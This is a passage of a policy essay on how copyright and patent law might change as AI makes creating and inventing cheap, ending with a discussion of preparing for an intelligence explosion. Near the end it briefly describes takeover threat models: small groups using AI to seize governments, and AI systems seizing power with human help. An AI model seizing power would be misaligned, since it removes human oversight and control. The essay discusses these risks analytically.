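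Lemley gives two reasons to doubt the traditional conclusion that the law must protect designs everywhere, or nobody will get paid for making them. Copyright owners brought 50,000 lawsuits and won harsher laws, yet they could not stop online piracy. Meanwhile, people produced more works of every type than ever before. If people create without effective exclusive rights, those rights mainly raise the price of things that would otherwise be cheap. Lemley compares IP to the rules that once shielded airlines, trucking and telephone companies from new competitors. Governments could not imagine how these industries would survive without protection, but the market often served customers better after the protection ended. He does not expect all IP to disappear, but he wants open competition to be the default and each exception to have a specific justification.

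The number of works is weak evidence, because it can rise while works that need large budgets decline. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute in 2025, also disputes the claim that piracy did little damage. He complains that scholars keep citing a 2007 study that found no harm to music sales, although almost all later studies found harm.

The extension to physical goods has drawn a different criticism. *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society* (Beebe, 2019) objects to "threshold rhetoric", the habit of announcing that society is on the verge of a new age. The anarchist Murray Bookchin made the same announcement about the machines of the 1960s. Beebe admits that he did it too, in 2010, when he called a "universal printer" an increasingly realistic possibility. By 2019 the press had lost its enthusiasm for 3D printing, and widespread use looked far off.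 Lemley had expected cheap local printing within our lifetimes, not within a few years, so the delay does not refute him. But if a legislature had abolished rights in designs in 2015 to make way for home printing, most of the benefit would still not have arrived.

Beebe also doubts that people will stop wanting scarce things. If everyone can have a good clock, some will want a clock that others lack, and he expects IP law to provide that scarcity. In 1955 an American judge stopped a company from selling a $30 imitation of the $175 Atmos clock because visitors to a buyer's home might confuse the two, though no buyer had. Lemley and Desai (2022), in *Scarcity, Regulation, and the Abundance Society*, see the same pattern in luxury brands, which they compare to the old sumptuary laws on who could wear what. This is a prediction about trade marks more than a reason to keep copyright, and courts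 can refuse to protect scarcity in this way. Singapore's Court of Appeal refused when Louis Vuitton sued over a cheaper watch with a similar flower pattern.

### Cheap copying and cheap creation

*Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do* (Burk, 2023) explains that authors hardly needed copyright when scribes copied books by hand, because copying was so slow. Printing and then the internet made copying cheap. Generative AI lowers the cost of creating the work itself.

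Suppose a novelist needs $40,000 to live on while she writes a book that will sell 10,000 copies. To recover that money, she has to charge $4 a copy more than a rival who copies the book. If an AI system can write a comparable book for $40, its publisher has to recover less than half a cent a copy, and may be able to do so just by being first on sale. Lemley's best evidence comes from the internet, which didn't reduce the $40,000 the novelist needs. AI makes his argument stronger for books that machines can write, but it doesn't weaken the case for protecting a book that still takes a person two years to write, provided that readers still want it.

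Deezer, a French music streaming service, has some of the best figures on what people do when music is cheap to make. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all tracks delivered on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that the uploader had software play the tracks to collect royalties. If the same share holds now, genuine listening to AI music is below half a percent of all streams.

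Part of the explanation may be that Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so a listener would have trouble finding even a good one. Sound quality probably doesn't put people off, since 97% of those in a survey for Deezer could not tell AI songs from a human one. But 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter AI music out, which suggests that many care who made a song even when they cannot hear the difference. Burk predicted something like this, and expects the law to shift towards certifying that a work is authentic. For now, human musicians have kept their audience on Deezer, and royalties still pay for the music people play. However, a long exclusive right is not needed as an incentive to produce 90,000 more tracks a day.

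### Who owns what a machine makes

American law gives no copyright to a work that a machine made alone. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and named his AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and he sued. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* reports that Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal in August 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". An appeals court agreed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. That decision leaves the human authorship requirement in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

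Few people who use AI are in Thaler's position, however. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that the ruling leaves open how much a person has to contribute to get copyright. Jason Allen is testing this with an image he made using the AI system Midjourney, which won a Colorado State Fair prize in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and in July 2026 he was asking a federal court to overturn that decision, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The office has registered hundreds of works that combine human and AI material. Some Chinese courts have protected AI images because the user chose details through prompts or edited the result.

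Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. Copyright lasts fifty years from creation and belongs to whoever made the arrangements for the work, which with a chatbot usually means the user. Lord Young, the minister responsible, wanted people to be able to invest in AI with confidence.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes to remove this protection. Computer-generated works may have been difficult and expensive to make in the 1980s, but they no longer are, so ministers see no clear market failure for copyright to correct. They found minimal evidence that anyone relies on the protection, and they note that the United States and China attract more AI investment without it. The law also seems to contradict itself, because it protects works with no human author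 only if they are original, and an original work has to express its author's personality. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered this part opposed keeping the protection, though most responses came from the creative industries.

The government will keep monitoring the section before it acts, and Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial* notes that the government set no timetable for repeal. Repeal would also remove only part of the protection for a fully AI-generated song. Its maker would lose the copyright in the tune and words but keep the one in the recording, because British law protects sound recordings and films as investments, whether or not anyone was creative.

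Parliament correctly foresaw in 1988 that computers would produce creative works, but it does not seem to have foreseen that they would do so for almost nothing. The case for giving these works copyright depended on the cost of producing them. The error did little harm only because hardly anyone used this copyright.

### When nobody can tell who made a work

On his blog TechnoLlama, the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz asks what would happen to these rules if AI became superintelligent without being conscious. The rule that an author must be human could stay as it is, however capable the machines became, but enforcing it requires being able to tell which works it excludes. Once nobody can, people who admit to using AI lose their rights while those who say nothing keep theirs, so the rule becomes "an honour system". Guadamuz thinks the law would then have to protect every work or give up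 copyright altogether. He presents this as speculation and says he is not calling for abolition.

Software companies may already face a version of this problem. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites Google's statement that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, and an estimate that AI generates about half of all new code. If none of that code has copyright, much of the code produced by one of the world's most profitable industries is in the public domain. He also allows that existing law may be adequate as it stands, and warns that the best-known refusals to protect AI works are all American. A programmer who directs an AI system, chooses among its answers and revises them may well contribute enough to own the result, while one who types a single request and accepts the output has a weaker claim.

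Guadamuz's choice between everything and nothing seems too stark. Deezer's software identifies AI tracks that most listeners cannot, although developers could train a model to evade it, and short passages of text or code give a detector less evidence. Courts can also make a songwriter who sues over a hit testify about how she wrote it, and the other side can demand her drafts. A superintelligence could forge the drafts, but she would still have to lie under oath. The rule would probably fail first for the many minor works that nobody would bother to sue over.

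Protecting everything machines create would be risky in a future of concentrated abundance. A company whose system wrote a million songs a day would own them all, and could accuse human songwriters of copying them. Copyright allows two people to write the same tune independently, but a songwriter with little money might settle rather than try to prove that she wrote hers without copying.

Copyright would face another problem even if everyone were honest about authorship. It stops other people from selling works that are substantially similar to the original. Guadamuz expects a superintelligence to produce endless variations, each just different enough to avoid infringement, which would leave the owner's exclusive right worth little. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that, regardless of similarity, an AI output should infringe a work if the system could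 not have produced the output without that work in its training data.

In the simplest version of the model, works are points in space and the system can produce anything that lies between them. Removing a work from the middle changes nothing, because the system can still produce the same things from the remaining works, but removing one at the edge shrinks the range of what it can produce. As people add more works of ordinary variety, almost everything the system produces stops depending on any single work, unless people also keep creating works far outside the existing range. Even a rule designed for AI might therefore protect only the most unusual human work.

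### What abolition would cost

Barnett's first argument for keeping IP is that investors would not fund expensive work without it. A studio that spends $100 million on a film does not know whether it will succeed, and pays for many that fail. A copier can wait and copy only the hits. AI may make some films much cheaper, but this would weaken the argument only for those films.

He also thinks that abolition would favour the largest technology companies. Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006, when users were uploading large amounts of other people's material. A company like Google can give works away because it makes money from the advertising, but an independent studio has only the film to sell. Works would not necessarily become free, either. Publishers and streaming services already put much of what they sell behind subscriptions, and without copyright they would have more reason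 to do so.

Abolishing copyright could do the most damage in software. In *Copyright & AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern judges copyright by whether it promotes progress, as Goldstein and Salib do. Gwern suspects that abolishing it would be good overall, but thinks it would be terrible for software. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common open-source licence, lets anyone copy and change a program, but whoever distributes a changed version must publish its source code on the same terms. A related licence, the AGPL, extends this duty to companies that let people use the program over a network. A company that breaks these terms infringes copyright, and companies comply mainly because they could be sued for it.

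Without that threat, large companies could take open-source programs, improve them in private and give nothing back. They would also stop handing out software, since any customer could legally copy and resell it. Gwern expects them to run everything on their own servers or on locked devices such as Apple's phones, so users would be unable to get the programs they had gained the right to copy.

AI could bring about part of this even if copyright is not abolished, because the GPL cannot bind AI-written code that nobody owns. A company might also avoid the licence by having an AI system rewrite an open-source program from a description of what it does, much as Guadamuz imagines for other works. But the same technique would work on closed programs. If a superintelligence could rebuild a program by watching how it behaves, keeping the code on a private server would no longer protect it, so Gwern's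 prediction would hold only until that became possible.

### Which changes a legislature could undo

Abolishing copyright would do the most good under shared abundance, where writers no longer need royalties and everyone could read and reuse what earlier generations made. In an ordinary future, it would take income from people whose work still costs a lot to produce. A legislature that had guessed wrong could restore copyright. Congress did this for many foreign works in 1996, and the Supreme Court later upheld it. But the films that nobody had financed in the meantime would still not exist, and the new law would not lead software companies to reopen code they had closed.

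A shorter term for new works is much easier to reverse, because it has no effect until the term runs out. If Congress cut the American term from the author's life plus seventy years to twenty years from publication, a novel published in 2027 would still be protected until 2047. If human writers turned out to need longer protection, Congress could extend the term before any of them lost income, just as it added twenty years to existing copyrights in 1998. The effect on incentives would also be small for most books. If a book's income falls by a tenth every year and its author discounts future money at 5% a year, the first twenty years account for about 95% of the book's value to the author.

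For the same reason, readers would wait two decades for any benefit. The Berne Convention, which nearly every country has joined, also requires protection for at least fifty years after the author's death. A country could give its own authors a shorter term but would still have to protect foreign authors for the full period. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested a separate term of two to ten years for AI-generated works. A shorter term would suit works that cost little to make, but it would give people a reason to claim that they had written the works themselves.

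Requiring registration would deal with the flood of minor works without anyone having to detect AI. At $50 a work, registering Deezer's 90,000 daily tracks would cost $4.5 million a day, while a songwriter could pay for the few songs she expected to earn money. The United States had a similar filter until 1978. Copyright lasted 28 years unless the owner renewed it, and around 1960 owners renewed only about 15% of registrations. The Berne Convention forbids such conditions for foreign works, so a registration requirement too would bind mainly a country's own authors. A legislature could drop the requirement at any time, but people who had missed a step might never get their rights back. The distributor of *Night of the Living Dead* left the copyright notice off the film in 1968, and anyone has been free to copy it since.

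Congress could attach an expiry clause to copyright itself or to the reform, with very different effects. If copyright were to end in 2040 unless Congress renewed it, a studio planning a film for 2039 could count on only one year of protection, so investment would fall well before 2040. Congress could instead apply a twenty-year term to works published between 2027 and 2037, and return to the old term for later works. Authors would know from the start how long their rights would last, and the experiment would end unless Congress renewed it.

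A trigger clause could shorten copyright terms once AI works made up most of what people read or played. The AI share of streams on Deezer is the right kind of measure, but a streaming service can raise or lower that share by changing what it recommends, so the legislature would need figures from companies with no stake in the result.

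## Whether to change patents when inventing becomes cheap

A patent, unlike a copyright, applies even to people who create the same thing independently. Someone who patents a valve can stop everyone else from making, selling or importing it, including a rival who invented the same valve a week later. In return, the inventor must publicly explain how the valve works, and after twenty years anyone can use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes most applications eighteen months after filing, so other engineers can study an invention long before they are free to copy it.

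An applicant must pass several tests to get such a strong right. The invention must be new, meaning nobody had already made it public, and it must be useful. It must also be nonobvious. An examiner judges this by asking whether a hypothetical person of ordinary skill who knows the earlier work in the field would have found the new step obvious. Finally, the inventor must be human.

Dorsey and Musk would abolish patents along with copyright. A more modest worry is that examiners will keep granting twenty-year monopolies after machines have made most inventions cheap to develop.

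### What a patent pays for

In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, the economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse (2026) thinks that lawyers have argued too much about whether a machine can be an inventor and too little about whether society should reward its inventions with patents. Lemley's argument began with cheap copying, but de Rassenfosse considers what happens if AI can produce candidate inventions for almost nothing. Many of them would then appear without any reward, so a patent on one would give its owner a windfall and make everyone else pay more for the product. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning an idea into something a company can sell costs a great deal.

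An invented example shows how much the exception matters. Leave out interest and the risk of failure, and suppose that a company will develop a product only if it can recover its costs before competitors arrive:

years of exclusivity needed = (cost of the idea + cost of development) ÷ yearly profit

| Product (amounts in $ million) | Idea | Development | Yearly profit | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
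| Gadget, human inventor | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Gadget, AI inventor | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Drug, human inventor | 200 | 1,000 | 120 | 10 |
| Drug, AI inventor | 20 | 1,000 | 120 | 8.5 |

AI makes the gadget's idea sixteen times cheaper, so the gadget company needs only a quarter as much protection as before. It might get that much by being first on sale. The drug's idea becomes ten times cheaper, but the drug company still needs 8.5 years of protection because most of the money goes on development. If AI also cut the cost of development to $100 million, one year would be enough. Anyone who wants to shorten drug patents because of AI therefore has to predict the cost of clinical trials, which forecasts of AI capabilities mostly do not cover.

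In an earlier article, *AI-Generated Inventions*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023) imagined a machine that invents at no cost, but could not say whether anyone would build it without the prospect of patents on its inventions. The question looks less pressing now that general-purpose models can invent, since AI companies build these models to sell to programmers, office workers and many other customers, and would do so even without patents on what the models invent.

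They found a stronger reason for patents in the cost of development. Before 1980 the US government usually kept the patents on inventions it had funded and let any company apply for a licence. Companies took licences on fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% where the government had let a company keep the patent. Companies may not bother to develop an invention that anyone can use, because competitors could copy the finished product. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, since companies would have asked to keep the inventions that looked most promising.

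### From a protein design to a medicine

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the company used its general-purpose models in November 2026 to design proteins that might do this. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 used the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins to propose shapes for small proteins that would bind to them. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11%) bound their target, with at least one success for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in the paper that introduced it.

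Anthropic had published a similar experiment in August, in which Claude itself chose and ran the specialised models. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (about 27%) bound.

At an 11% success rate, a company has to test about nine designs to find one that binds, which is cheap by the standards of drug research. But a protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still be poisonous, break down before it reaches the right tissue, or work no better than an existing drug. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $2.6 billion. They work at Google DeepMind, which has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do, yet they call an AI-proposed molecule merely a starting point for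 clinical testing that can take a decade. The cost per approved drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computers made design easier. AI may help companies recruit patients, but trials still need human volunteers, and suitable ones would be harder to find as treatments target narrower groups of patients.

Cheap design could even make the present term too short for drugs. The twenty years run from the date of filing. If a company files on a protein in 2026 and finishes testing in 2036, it has ten years left to sell the drug under patent, a little more than the 8.5 in the example. If the company had so many promising designs that this one waited five years for testing to begin, only five years would remain, and the company would probably drop the drug. American law can add up to five years for time lost to trials and regulatory approval, but not for time a design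 spends waiting for trials to start.

### Who counts as the inventor

Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that the Patent Act allows only human inventors because it describes an inventor as an "individual". British and Australian courts have also ruled against Thaler, and the European Patent Convention also requires a human inventor. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that the country does not examine applications.

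These rulings settle who can be named as an inventor, but not how much a person has to contribute when AI does much of the inventing. In the United States, USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, in effect since November 2025, treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. A person who uses one is the inventor if she "conceived" the invention. This means she had a specific solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan, and had worked it out fully enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research.

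The office's 2024 guidance applied a test for joint inventors, based on how significant each person's contribution was. In its new guidance, the office drops that test for a person working alone with AI, reasoning that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor and so there is nobody to compare the person with. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the underlying court decisions have not changed. In their view, the new administration has only told examiners to read the same cases more flexibly and lean towards granting patents.

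Some AI inventions fit this law badly. In 2025 a team looking for new antibiotics used AI to generate nearly thirty million candidate molecules, then made and tested 22. One was highly effective against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. Nobody on the team knew its structure until the software produced it. The researchers had chosen the problem and set the criteria. That resembles a research plan, but they could argue that they completed the idea by selecting and testing the molecule. If a court disagreed, the molecule would have no legal inventor, and any patent on it would be invalid.

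Examiners rarely raise the issue, because the patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. But years later, a competitor trying to invalidate a valuable patent may demand to see the laboratory's records. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that anyone valuing an AI-assisted patent should treat doubt about who invented it as a separate risk and allow for it in the price.

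Applicants can reduce the risk of losing a patent by not disclosing their use of AI. *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* (Rai, 2025) presents evidence that fear of losing patents may already be making researchers less open about using AI. Guadamuz described copyright's human-author rule as an honour system, and patent law's human-inventor rule could become one too. The human-inventor rule is also a poor way to prevent the windfalls that worry de Rassenfosse, because it can invalidate the patent on a drug that cost a billion dollars to test as easily as the patent on a gadget.

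### Five ways to change the law

A legislature could refuse patents for AI inventions. This would do little harm for the gadget, but no company would pay to test the drug unless something else kept competitors away. The rule would also be easy to evade. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman note that when the USPTO gave applications for business methods an extra review in 2000, applicants reworded theirs to avoid it. An applicant who stood to lose a whole patent would try harder. A company that obeyed the rule might employ chemists to do slowly what a model could do in an afternoon, just to get a patent. Giving AI inventions shorter patents would raise the same problems and also conflict with TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property, which requires patents to last at least twenty years from filing.

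A stricter test of nonobviousness would avoid the question of who or what made the invention. Examiners would assume that the test's imaginary person of ordinary skill has the AI tools normally used in the field. If an engineer with an ordinary subscription could have got an invention by asking an AI for it, nobody could patent it. Examiners now largely ignore publications from unrelated fields because a human engineer would not have read them. They might have to start considering these publications, since a model may have been trained on nearly all of them.

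The standard would rise as the tools improved, so Congress would not have to guess when they will improve. In an ordinary future, the standard would rise slowly and most patents would survive. Courts could also introduce it case by case, without a new statute.

But examiners would find it hard to apply. Once they know the answer, they can easily write a prompt that leads a model to it. They would also struggle to distinguish the system that made an invention from the ordinary system that supposedly could have. And a small firm that does not use AI would have to meet the same standard as competitors that do.

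Some writers expect the non-obviousness standard to keep rising until no invention can meet it. *Patent law and the superintelligence of transhumanism* argues that problems stay equally hard while computing power grows, so a superintelligence would eventually find every solution obvious. Perritt (2026), in *Creative Destruction for the Patent System?*, describes a scenario in which everything becomes invented and obvious at the same time. He doubts this would destroy the patent system, but thinks patents could become irrelevant. That might be good for gadgets, but it would be a serious problem for drugs, because testing a molecule costs just as much when the molecule is obvious.

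Rai proposes requiring applicants to give more evidence that an invention is useful, by showing that it works. She would also tighten the rules on which publications can block a patent. She is concerned that some companies patent speculative AI output and that other people merely publish it. Either can prevent a later researcher who does careful work from getting a patent, because the invention is no longer new. Rai argues that also judging inventorship and nonobviousness by reliability would preserve a role for humans, so that using AI need not put a patent at risk.

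The USPTO has tried something similar before. In the 1990s, new sequencing machines led to a flood of applications for DNA fragments whose function nobody knew. The office estimated that one examiner would need more than ninety years to get through them. It pushed successfully for a stricter test of usefulness that required applicants to say what the gene containing the fragment did.

It is hard to decide how much evidence a patent should require. If binding in a laboratory were enough, OpenAI's 35 successful proteins would all qualify, although none is close to being a medicine. If a company had to complete human trials first, it would spend most of the development money before it had any patent protection. An intermediate requirement, such as good results in animals, would exclude most speculative claims, at least until robots can run those experiments cheaply too.

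To encourage the development of medicines, a legislature could rely less on patents and more on exclusive rights that the drug regulator enforces. American law already restricts approval of copies that rely on the original company's trials, for about five years if the drug is a new small molecule and twelve if it is a biological product such as a therapeutic protein. Rai expects exclusive rights of this kind to become the main incentive if the cost of innovation falls dramatically across many fields.

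This fits the example better than a patent does. The period begins when the drug is approved, so a design that waits five years for a trial loses no protection, and twelve years is more than the 8.5 needed. The protection applies regardless of who invented the molecule or whether it was obvious. A competitor can still get its version approved by running its own trials, but hardly anyone will do that while trials cost a billion dollars. If trials became cheap, competitors would run them and the protection would weaken, but by then the first company would have less to recover.

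De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also consider a future in which everyone already knows, or can cheaply find out, every molecule that might make a useful drug. There would be no drugs left to invent, but someone would still have to test them. They suggest that governments might auction the exclusive right to test and sell each drug, as they auction radio frequencies. The government would need to cancel the right if the winner didn't use it. Otherwise, a large drug company could buy the rights to drugs that would compete with its own and never test or sell them.

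Regulatory exclusivity does not help where no regulator has to approve the product. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars learning to manufacture a new battery material, and competitors could then copy the result. A patent that requires strong proof seems better for such inventions.

Two lawyers at an American patent law firm propose letting an invention's owner apply for a patent without naming an inventor. They argue that the current rules push applicants to name people who did not really invent anything, and that the resulting patents may be impossible to correct. Their proposal would remove the reason to hide the use of AI and would protect a molecule like the antibiotic. It would also make patents easier to get on inventions that cost little to make, while de Rassenfosse's argument supports making them harder to get. Patent firms earn fees from applications, so they have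 an interest in the proposal. The change would be safer if Congress also tightened the test of nonobviousness.

### If inventors keep their discoveries secret

The main objection to weaker patents is that companies would stop publishing their inventions and keep them as trade secrets instead. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder keeps it confidential, so a company that hides a manufacturing process may keep it from everyone else for much longer than the twenty years a patent usually lasts. Perritt reports that inventors already rely more on secrecy and on being first to market.

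Publication does have measurable benefits. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman cite a study finding that American companies agreed licences sooner once the USPTO began to publish applications at eighteen months, before deciding whether to grant the patent. A possible buyer can find a published invention, and the inventor can describe it without fear that the buyer will take it. Easier licensing matters more if the inventors are AI developers with no factories and no wish to run clinical trials.

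How much the public would lose from secrecy depends on the invention. Secrecy hardly works for drugs, because a competitor can buy a pill and analyse it. It works well for processes inside a factory or a data centre, and companies already keep many of these secret. Secrecy does less harm when inventing is cheap. If one company's AI found a process in a week, another company's AI can probably find it too, so the public loses much less than if the process had taken a human team ten years. But keeping the results of expensive experiments secret, particularly failed ones, would still do harm. If five companies each test a molecule that a sixth has secretly found to be poisonous, they waste a great deal of money and put volunteers at risk.

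AI may also make publication less attractive to inventors, even if patents stay as strong as they are now. A competitor can give a published application to a model and ask for a molecule that does the same job but falls just outside the patent. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, Quinn (2026) warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery while helping to find new medicines. So a legislature that kept patent law unchanged to encourage publication might still see more secrecy. Regulatory exclusivity would also help with this problem, since it does not depend on how well the company drafted its claims.

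Publication is also not always desirable. If Nielsen is right that science will discover recipes for ruin, the patent system could put one in a public database. The US government can order an inventor to keep a dangerous invention secret, but officials would first have to notice it among a very large number of applications.

### If a few companies patent whole fields

Keeping patents as they are has the opposite risk. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) expects that one capable system could generate and screen enormous numbers of patentable molecules, materials and processes. King helped build Adam, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own experiments, and he warns that systems like it could concentrate scientific power. Because patents also bind independent inventors, a company that filed first on a whole class of battery materials could stop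 everyone else from using them for twenty years.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman expect that beyond some point an invention machine would produce mostly inventions of very little value, worth patenting only because they enlarge the owner's collection. They also expect more patent thickets, in which many owners hold overlapping rights and a manufacturer needs dozens of licences to make one product. Firms that make nothing could buy such patents cheaply and demand payment from manufacturers. Competing manufacturers often settle disputes by licensing patents to one another, but this does not work against a firm with no products, because it needs no licences.

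Koepsell (2017), in *Can the Singularity Be Patented?*, worried that patent thickets like those around the smartphone would delay the technologies leading to the singularity, by which he meant a future in which machine intelligence transforms society. He wanted people to work through the legal problems before it arrives. Patents would be an odd way to slow these technologies, even for someone who fears catastrophe and might welcome the delay, because they would slow cautious and reckless developers alike and would hold up the companies with the most patents least.

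One remedy is to charge higher fees as a company accumulates patents, although the company could spread them across subsidiaries. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also suggest that the patent office could certify a machine that reliably produces patentable inventions, then presume that patents on its inventions are valid. Those patents would be granted quickly but with limits, such as a shorter life or a duty to license on fair terms, and owners could still use the ordinary route for their best inventions. De Rassenfosse et al. acknowledge that certification might make concentration worse. This seems likely, because a company that wants to block a field may gain more from ten thousand weak patents than from ten strong ones.

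Competitors could respond by publishing AI-generated inventions in bulk so that nobody can patent them. A project called All Prior Art has already tried this. Bulk publication would protect small manufacturers from a dominant company, but it would also stop anyone from patenting a drug that happened to be among the published inventions. Rai therefore wants stricter rules about what can block a patent.

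### Patents that outlast the forecasts

A patent application filed in December 2026 can produce a patent that lasts until December 2046, eight years after Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world. Later progress in AI does not make the patent invalid, because courts judge whether an invention was obvious by what skilled people could do when the inventor filed. A gadget that seemed clever in 2027 could still be under patent in the 2040s, when any household AI could design it in a second. Such patents would keep some prices high for no good reason under shared abundance, and would give the owners of the machines another way to exclude others under concentrated abundance.

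For this reason, waiting does more harm with patents than with most rules. The USPTO grants more than 300,000 patents a year. If Congress waited until 2038 to raise the standard for new applications, patents from applications filed in 2037 would run until 2057. Congress could try to cancel existing patents, but the owners would sue for compensation, and investors would trust later patents less. A stricter test of nonobviousness is one change that a legislature or the courts could safely make now, because it would exclude very little if AI turns out to invent very little.

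Congress has more room to change what owners pay. American patent owners must already pay three renewal fees to keep a patent, and a much higher final fee would lead many of them to give up patents on cheap gadgets. A company that earned $120 million a year from a drug would readily pay it, but unfortunately so would a rich AI company that was using its patents to keep rivals out of a field.

A trigger clause could deal with that case. For patents filed from 2028 onwards, Congress might let anyone use the invention for a set royalty once official figures show that development costs in that industry have fallen below a stated level. Owners would have known about the condition when they applied, so they could not easily claim that Congress had taken their property. TRIPS allows compulsory licences under certain conditions, which might make such a clause easier to defend than a shorter patent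 term. But the figures would have to come from the patent owners, who would have a strong incentive to report high costs.

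## Whether to agree on power and resources before superintelligence arrives

Congress can change most of American patent law by itself, but rivals would have to agree on which countries or companies will control the wealth and military power that superintelligence may create. They may be willing to agree only while none of them knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle advanced AI, argues that governments should therefore settle some of these questions early. An "intelligence explosion" here means a very rapid and sustained rise in what AI systems can do.

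### A century of change in ten years

The argument starts with how fast research effort grows, which for humans is less than 5% a year. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's early 2025 figures, the computing power AI companies had for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the work they got from each unit of it about tenfold. Together these would increase the amount of research AI can do about 25-fold a year. This adds little to the world's total while AI does little research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, the total goes from growing a few per cent a year to multiplying many times over each year.

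Progress would speed up by much less than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold rise in research effort. They raise the figure to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They would expect research effort to rise about ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even if companies could no longer make training runs bigger.

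The allowance for experiments is a guess, and much depends on it. A thousand times as much thinking doesn't make a patient in a drug trial respond any sooner. They reply that mathematics, computer science and simulated biology could advance far enough to make up a century's worth of progress overall, and that AI would design much better experiments. If so, progress would be very uneven. Surveillance software might arrive decades early, and many medicines only a little early.

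MacAskill's forecast for AI itself is also milder than the paper's title suggests. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his best guess that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. But the case for preparing doesn't depend on a tenfold acceleration, because parliaments and treaty negotiations would not speed up at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a world in which technology advances at the usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a far riskier course.

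### Why not leave these problems to later AI?

According to one version of the "either way" argument, only alignment needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. They think chemists who search for drugs by hand just before AI can do it will add little, and that most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait.

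Waiting for superintelligence to help fails if the problem arrives first. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a government or an AI company. The group would then control the superintelligence that everyone else was counting on for help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since an AI system could seize power more easily with powerful people helping it.

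It also fails when people have to act early to be ready in time. Countries take years to negotiate a treaty, and ministers will still need time to read it even if they have very capable AI advisers. Politicians also hold office for years, so if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the American president elected in 2024 will still be in office when superhuman AI researchers arrive. Officials may not have access to good AI advice either. In 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Some people will also lose influence. For example, AI researchers can now put pressure on a reckless company by refusing to work for it, but that will have little effect once AI does their jobs.

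Early rules may last a long time even if nobody intended them to. The last major international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years. The norms that governments are now forming on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build in the 2030s.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter who put the chance of AI takeover at about 90% objected that this danger makes all the others irrelevant. Moorhouse replied that, other things equal, someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should consider work against it sixty times as important as someone who puts it at 1% does. But the first person should still consider other preparation about 0.4 times as important as the second does, because they put the chance of no takeover at 40% and 99% respectively. His answer is sound as long as the other preparation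 does not itself make takeover more likely.

### An agreement between the United States and China

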